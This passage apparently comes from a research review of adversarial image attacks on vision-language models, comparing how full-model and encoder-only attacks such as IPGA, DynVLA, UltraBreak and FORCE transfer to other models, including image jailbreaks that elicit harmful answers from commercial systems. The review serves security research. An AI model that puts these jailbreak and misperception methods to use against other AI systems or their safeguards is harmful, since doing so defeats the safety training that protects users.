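The encoder-only attacks also benefited from some tuning on the victim models. M-Attack scored 29 percent on Claude 3.5 with a step size used only for that model, and 26 percent with its usual setting. Jia and colleagues chose three of IAU-FOA's settings by comparing results on the six commercial models in their main test. They did not use the five models added in August to choose settings, and average success on those models was 66.7 percent, so the attack does not depend on such tuning. A full-model attack not tuned for transfer would still start at a disadvantage.

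The task also suits encoder-only attacks, which can aim for the target picture's features instead of a particular sentence. All of these tests concern misperception, so they don't show how well CLIP ensembles would work for jailbreaks.

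## Attempts to make full-model attacks transfer

Several research groups have tried to make full-model attacks transfer better, and each attempt also tests a suspected cause of failure. For example, if an attack fails on other models because it depends on the surrogate's exact weights, varying those weights during optimization should improve transfer. An improvement supports that explanation, provided the method changed nothing else.

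Seven studies from 2024 to 2026 tested ways to make full-model attacks transfer better, and most found an improvement. In four of them, though, the main victim models contained the surrogate's encoder or a close version of it. Only two of the seven included an encoder-only attack for comparison, so the other five can't show that a full-model attack caught up with an encoder-only one.

### Reading the loss at the projector

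Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance* that encoder-only attacks neglect the projector. Their Intermediate Projector Guided Attack (IPGA) computes its loss at the output of a Q-Former, the type of projector in BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. A Q-Former uses 32 learned query vectors to extract information from the image features, and the language model receives the 32 resulting vectors instead of the features.

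Developers train a Q-Former in two stages. They first train it on image-caption pairs with its own small text network, then connect it to a large language model. IPGA uses the first-stage version, so its gradient passes through the Q-Former but not through a large language model. This places IPGA between an encoder-only and a full-model attack.

The Q-Former loss has three parts. The first pulls the best-matching of the 32 outputs towards the target caption's vector. The second makes the Q-Former's text network more likely to write that caption, and the third makes its matching classifier accept the image and caption as a pair. Each part also pushes the image away from its original caption. To change a whole caption, Cao and colleagues add an encoder loss:

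$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Q-Former}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{encoder}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.25.$$

To change the answer to a single question, they use the Q-Former loss alone.

They compared IPGA with three encoder-only attacks: the two by Zhao and colleagues and a newer one called Chain of Attack. Every attack used a perturbation budget of 8/255, 200 steps and the same optimizer. On the open victims, each attack also used the victim's own vision encoder. Zhang and colleagues criticize much of the encoder-only literature for assuming this access. The table shows the best encoder-only result for each victim. Caption scores measure the similarity between the victim's caption and the target, and question scores are the percentage of questions for which the victim gave the false answer the attacker wanted.

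| Victim | Projector | Captions: encoder-only | Captions: IPGA | Questions: encoder-only | Questions: IPGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 0.785 | 0.827 | 81.6% | 83.0% |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 0.749 | 0.806 | 76.8% | 83.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 0.708 | 0.751 | 64.6% | 66.6% |
| LLaVA | Linear | 0.691 | 0.708 | 61.2% | 66.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Linear | 0.618 | 0.631 | 51.6% | 53.9% |

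In captioning, IPGA gains 0.04 to 0.06 on victims with a Q-Former and 0.01 to 0.02 on the two without one. This pattern would be expected if the projector matters, but it does not appear in question answering, where the two largest gains are on InstructBLIP, which has a Q-Former, and LLaVA, which does not.

Cao and colleagues used the same budgets and encoders for both kinds of attack, but stronger encoder-only baselines exist. Their three baselines match a single vector summarizing the whole image. When Mei and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5, targeting such a vector was less effective than targeting patch features, so a patch-level baseline might have closed the gap.

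The test of $\alpha$ is cleaner because only the encoder loss remains at $\alpha = 0$. Captioning results improved when the Q-Former loss was added, peaked at $\alpha = 0.25$, and fell without the encoder loss, so the best attack needed both losses.

The likelihood of the target caption had the greatest influence of the three Q-Former terms. An ordinary full-model attack maximizes the same kind of quantity, which suggests that a text-likelihood loss can transfer when it comes from a small network independent of any particular large language model. But Cao and colleagues report no comparison with a fully trained Q-Former, so they do not show that avoiding the language model caused the gain. Gupta and colleagues' post-projector perturbations transferred between VLMs, which also suggests that passing through a language model does not necessarily prevent transfer.

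In tests on 100 images with commercial models, IPGA produced the intended false answer for 24 images with GPT and 15 with Gemini, compared with 18 and 8 for the best encoder-only attack. Either difference could be due to chance. CLIP ensembles have much higher success rates on commercial models, but those tests used different tasks, several surrogates and often twice the budget.

### Varying how the model reads the image

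Another approach keeps the large language model in the optimization. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability in MLLMs via Dynamic Vision-Language Alignment Attack*, Gu, Gu and colleagues (2025) suspect that full-model attacks fit the way one particular model connects images with text. They tested this on ten versions of BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which all use the EVA-CLIP encoder but have different language models.

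The attack succeeded only if the victim model answered "unknown" when asked to classify the image. MiniGPT-4 writes long answers, so only its first sentence had to match. The revised attack, DynVLA, picks a random spot in the image at every step and increases the Q-Former's attention to the patches around it. This changes how the Q-Former weights the encoder's features, but not the features themselves.

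The averages below cover the nine models other than the surrogate, with a budget of 16/255.

| Surrogate (language model) | Ordinary full-model attack | DynVLA |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (OPT-2.7B) | 6% | 25% |
| BLIP-2 (FlanT5-xxl) | 17% | 56% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 7% | 48% |
| InstructBLIP (FlanT5-xxl) | 27% | 65% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-7B) | 6% | 11% |

The ordinary attack also shows how much the parts after the encoder matter for an exact reply. Images made on InstructBLIP with FlanT5-xxl succeeded 73 percent of the time on BLIP-2 with the same language model, but only 13 to 30 percent on the other eight models. InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 probably also have similar projectors, because InstructBLIP started from BLIP-2's weights.

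Because the encoder was the same throughout, DynVLA's gains support the view that ordinary attacks overfit to the components after the encoder. But DynVLA's shifts in attention may also keep the attack from relying on a few patches, much as random cropping does. Randomly resizing the image also helped, though less than DynVLA. Momentum, which changes only the optimizer's steps, did not help.

The ordinary attack stopped improving once the perturbation budget exceeded 8/255, while DynVLA kept improving. Gu and colleagues think the ordinary attack was overfitting. If so, it used the larger budget for details that only the surrogate responds to.

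DynVLA did little for LLaVA, which has no Q-Former. Gu and colleagues instead varied the attention inside LLaVA's language model, but success on the most vulnerable related model rose only from 4.3 to 5.7 percent. They also had difficulty getting the exact target reply from Gemini, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision, although some answers contained the target word. They did not include an encoder-only baseline.

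### Varying the image

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Typography Leads Semantic Diversifying*, argue that for good transfer, the information in the image should vary during optimization, and the variation should affect language as well as vision. Their method prints random words on the image at each step before computing the full-model gradient. In their view, this meets both conditions because printed words can change a VLM's description of a picture. The words are used only to compute the gradient, and the perturbation in the finished image stays within a budget of 16/255.

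They used 300 photographs and counted an attack as successful if the victim model's description contained the word "suicide". InstructBLIP-7B was the surrogate for the first three rows below, and LLaVA-1.5-7B was the surrogate for the last two. Each figure is an average over two to four versions of the victim model.

| Victims | Ordinary attack | Random resizing and padding | Blending in another picture | Printed words |
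|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 16% | 36% | 33% | 54% |
| InstructBLIP | 25% | 37% | 36% | 62% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 8% | 12% | 10% | 26% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 2% | 23% | 29% | 22% |

All three kinds of variation helped on average, which supports the first condition. The evidence for the second is weaker. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, only printed words meaningfully changed the language information, but blending in another picture worked better than printed words on LLaVA-1.6.

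The effect of a repair also depends on the target and the measure. When the target word was "unknown", Cheng and colleagues measured how well the victim's description still matched the picture. With InstructBLIP as the surrogate, the average score was 25.6 for unaltered images, 18.0 under the ordinary attack and 16.1 with printed words. Random resizing and padding weakened the attack, raising the score to 21.5. The ordinary attack disrupted descriptions on other models quite well, even though it rarely produced the word "suicide" in the other test.

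These victims had the same type of encoder as their surrogate. In what Cheng and colleagues call the cross-encoder case, they optimized one image on both surrogates and tested it on all 13 victims. Printed words again helped on almost every model, but the two surrogates covered both types of encoder, so the test does not show transfer to an unfamiliar type. The study did not include an encoder-only attack.

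### Adding surrogates

In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, attacks made with a single surrogate succeeded on GPT-4o at most 16 percent of the time. Using both Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 as surrogates raised this to 41 percent, and adding two more models raised it by another four points. With about 200 test cases, the gain from the second surrogate is too large to be chance, but the last four points could be.

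These surrogates are complete VLMs, and the gradients do pass through their language models. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{m \in S} w_m \log P_m(y \mid x+\delta,\, p) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{m \in S} D_m(x+\delta).$$

The first sum is a full-model loss, weighted by $w_m$, that makes each surrogate more likely to write the tokens $y$. The second uses only the encoders and pulls the altered image's features towards the average features of a chosen set of pictures and away from those of the original image. On a system built around Qwen-VL, which was also one of the surrogates, attacks using only the first sum succeeded in 45 percent of cases, those using only the second in 39 percent, and those using both in 82 percent.

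The paper does not repeat that test on GPT-4o, so the gain from a second surrogate could come from either term. Adding LLaVA also adds another encoder. The paper suggests that most of the transfer comes from what CLIP-based models share, which would point to the encoders as the source.

The paper does include a new run of X-Transfer, Huang and colleagues' attack on CLIP encoders, which is close to an encoder-only baseline. On the same test cases and with a budget of 8/255, X-Transfer succeeded 36 percent of the time on GPT-4o and 32 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 41 and 39 percent for the mixed attack. Each difference has a margin of error of roughly ten points, and the paper does not report how many encoders the X-Transfer run used. The mixed attack may be slightly better, but these results do not establish that.

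Adding surrogates has helped less with jailbreaks. *FORCE* (2025) optimized images on both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP rather than LLaVA-1.5 alone. Success rose from 53 to 60 percent on Idefics3 but fell from 61 to 59 percent on LLaVA-1.6 and from 5 to 4 percent on Qwen2.5-VL. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreaks optimized on ensembles transferred only when the surrogates were closely related to the victim model.

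### Repairs for image jailbreaks

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* suggests that ensembles alone may not constrain the image enough, and that reliable transfer may need better constraints, regularization or optimization. Three later studies take this approach, but none compares its attack with an encoder-only one.

Wang and colleagues blame overfitting to the surrogate's exact weights. In their Simulated Ensemble Attack, the random variation of the encoder's weights lets one model stand in for a group of near-copies. They tested this weight noise and the added instruction separately on a version of Qwen2-VL-7B that had been fully fine-tuned on safety data:

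| | Ordinary prompt | Added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No weight noise | 0% | 1.9% |
| Weight noise | 17.7% | 86.5% |

The added instruction alone also succeeded 1.9 percent of the time, so an image made without weight noise added nothing. An image made with weight noise had a large effect, which strongly supports the suspected cause, at least for transfer between a model and its fine-tuned copies.

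Wang and colleagues also tested the images without the added instruction, asking the fine-tuned model to continue passages chosen to provoke toxic text. One classifier labeled 15 percent of the continuations toxic without an attack, 8 percent with an ordinary attack image and 58 percent with the repaired one, which confirms that the image itself matters. But the repaired images transferred poorly to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, so small random changes to the weights evidently do not reproduce the difference between separately trained models.

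The UltraBreak attack by Cui and colleagues constrains the image and uses a loss based on meaning. These changes address two suspected causes of poor transfer, fine pixel detail and the demand for exact wording. Cui and colleagues tested each change separately on AdvBench requests. The last column averages the results for Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V, leaving out LLaVA-1.6, which gave harmful answers to 91 percent of the requests without any image.

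| Version | Surrogate (Qwen2-VL-7B) | Three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt, no image | 10.2% | 4.3% |
| Loss based on meaning, unconstrained image | 63.3% | 13.1% |
| Loss based on exact wording, constrained image | 57.7% | 23.9% |
| Loss based on meaning, constrained image | 72.7% | 45.9% |

Constraining the image more than tripled success on the other models but raised it only slightly on the surrogate. The less literal loss nearly doubled success on the other models. These results support both suspected causes, this time for transfer between models from different families. Attacks with an exact target also transferred to some extent once the image was constrained, so requiring exact wording does not rule out transfer.

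The constraints produced images with patterns that resemble writing. Cui and colleagues suggest that these patterns transfer because developers train many VLMs to read text in images. Results from FigStep, which puts part of a harmful request in the image as ordinary text, make this more plausible. On SafeBench, FigStep succeeded 66.5 percent of the time on five models other than the surrogate, close to UltraBreak's 71.1 percent. FigStep requires no optimization, but it needs a new image for every request.

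UltraBreak's gains on commercial models were smaller. Average success on GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku rose from 20.0 percent without an attack to 32.3 percent. UltraBreak does not restrict itself to small perturbations, and its images are visibly artificial, so these rates are not comparable with those of attacks limited to 8/255 or 16/255.

*FORCE*, short for feature over-reliance correction, attributes poor transfer to a related kind of fragility. A standard jailbreak image made on LLaVA-1.5 could fail if its pixels changed by as little as 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, or if the model's weights changed very slightly. Mixing in the internal features of an ordinary image showed that the attack was most fragile in the early layers. At layer 11 it needed to keep more than 90 percent of its own features, while at layer 31 it still worked with 60 percent. The attack also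 depended more on fine-grained patterns as the optimization continued.

The repair encourages the attack to tolerate changes in early-layer features and weakens the fine patterns. It had a budget of 32/255, and the attacker could try up to 100 different images per request. These are the success rates on one set of 100 harmful requests:

| Victim | Ordinary attack | FORCE |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 84% | 92% |
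| LLaVA-1.6 | 61% | 69% |
| Idefics3 | 53% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 2% |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 70 percent on the commercial models across three sets of requests, but no commercial result improved by more than three percentage points.

The higher rates on open models are also hard to interpret because the main results do not show how often the victim models would comply over 100 attempts with unaltered images. On Idefics3, adding random noise as strong as the whole perturbation budget left FORCE's success rate almost unchanged, at 62 to 63 percent. The paper presents this as evidence that the attack is robust, but Idefics3 might have answered many of the requests without the attack.

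Random resizing and padding nearly matched FORCE, with 92 percent on InstructBLIP, 62 percent on Idefics3 and 9 percent on Qwen2.5-VL. The results are compatible with overfitting to fine detail but give little reason to single out early layers as the cause.

### What only a full-model loss can specify

A full-model loss can target the exact words of a reply, including words that don't describe anything in a picture. An encoder-only loss can make an image resemble a cat to the model, but no ordinary picture corresponds to the reply "I don't know". Gu and colleagues tried both kinds of target with DynVLA, which made every victim model answer "cat" more than 80 percent of the time but had less success with "unknown", "I am sorry" and "I don't know".

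For the target reply "cat", an encoder-only attack would have been a natural baseline. Liu, Chen and colleagues had used twelve CLIP encoders to make GPT-4o mention a cat 99 percent of the time, although this is easier than getting a one-word answer. For "I don't know", an encoder-only attacker first has to find image features that would produce that reply. Bailey and colleagues tried to match an image's features to those of a text prompt, but could not get them close enough for this to work. FigStep's results suggest that an encoder-only attack could instead aim for the features of a picture containing written instructions.

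The full-model loss also includes the prompt, so an attack can target the answer to one question, but attacks on specific questions transfer less well. With InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) as the surrogate, DynVLA made the other nine models reply "unknown" 48 percent of the time for classification prompts, 26 percent for captioning prompts and 11 percent for questions about a particular image. Each victim model received the same prompt as the surrogate.

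However, an attack can sometimes change a single answer without using a large language model. IPGA's Q-Former loss could make a model misstate what a crate was made of while still answering correctly that the picture showed ripe apples. Across the five open victim models, IPGA left accuracy on unrelated questions 5 to 20 points higher than Chain of Attack did, and produced the intended false answer more often.
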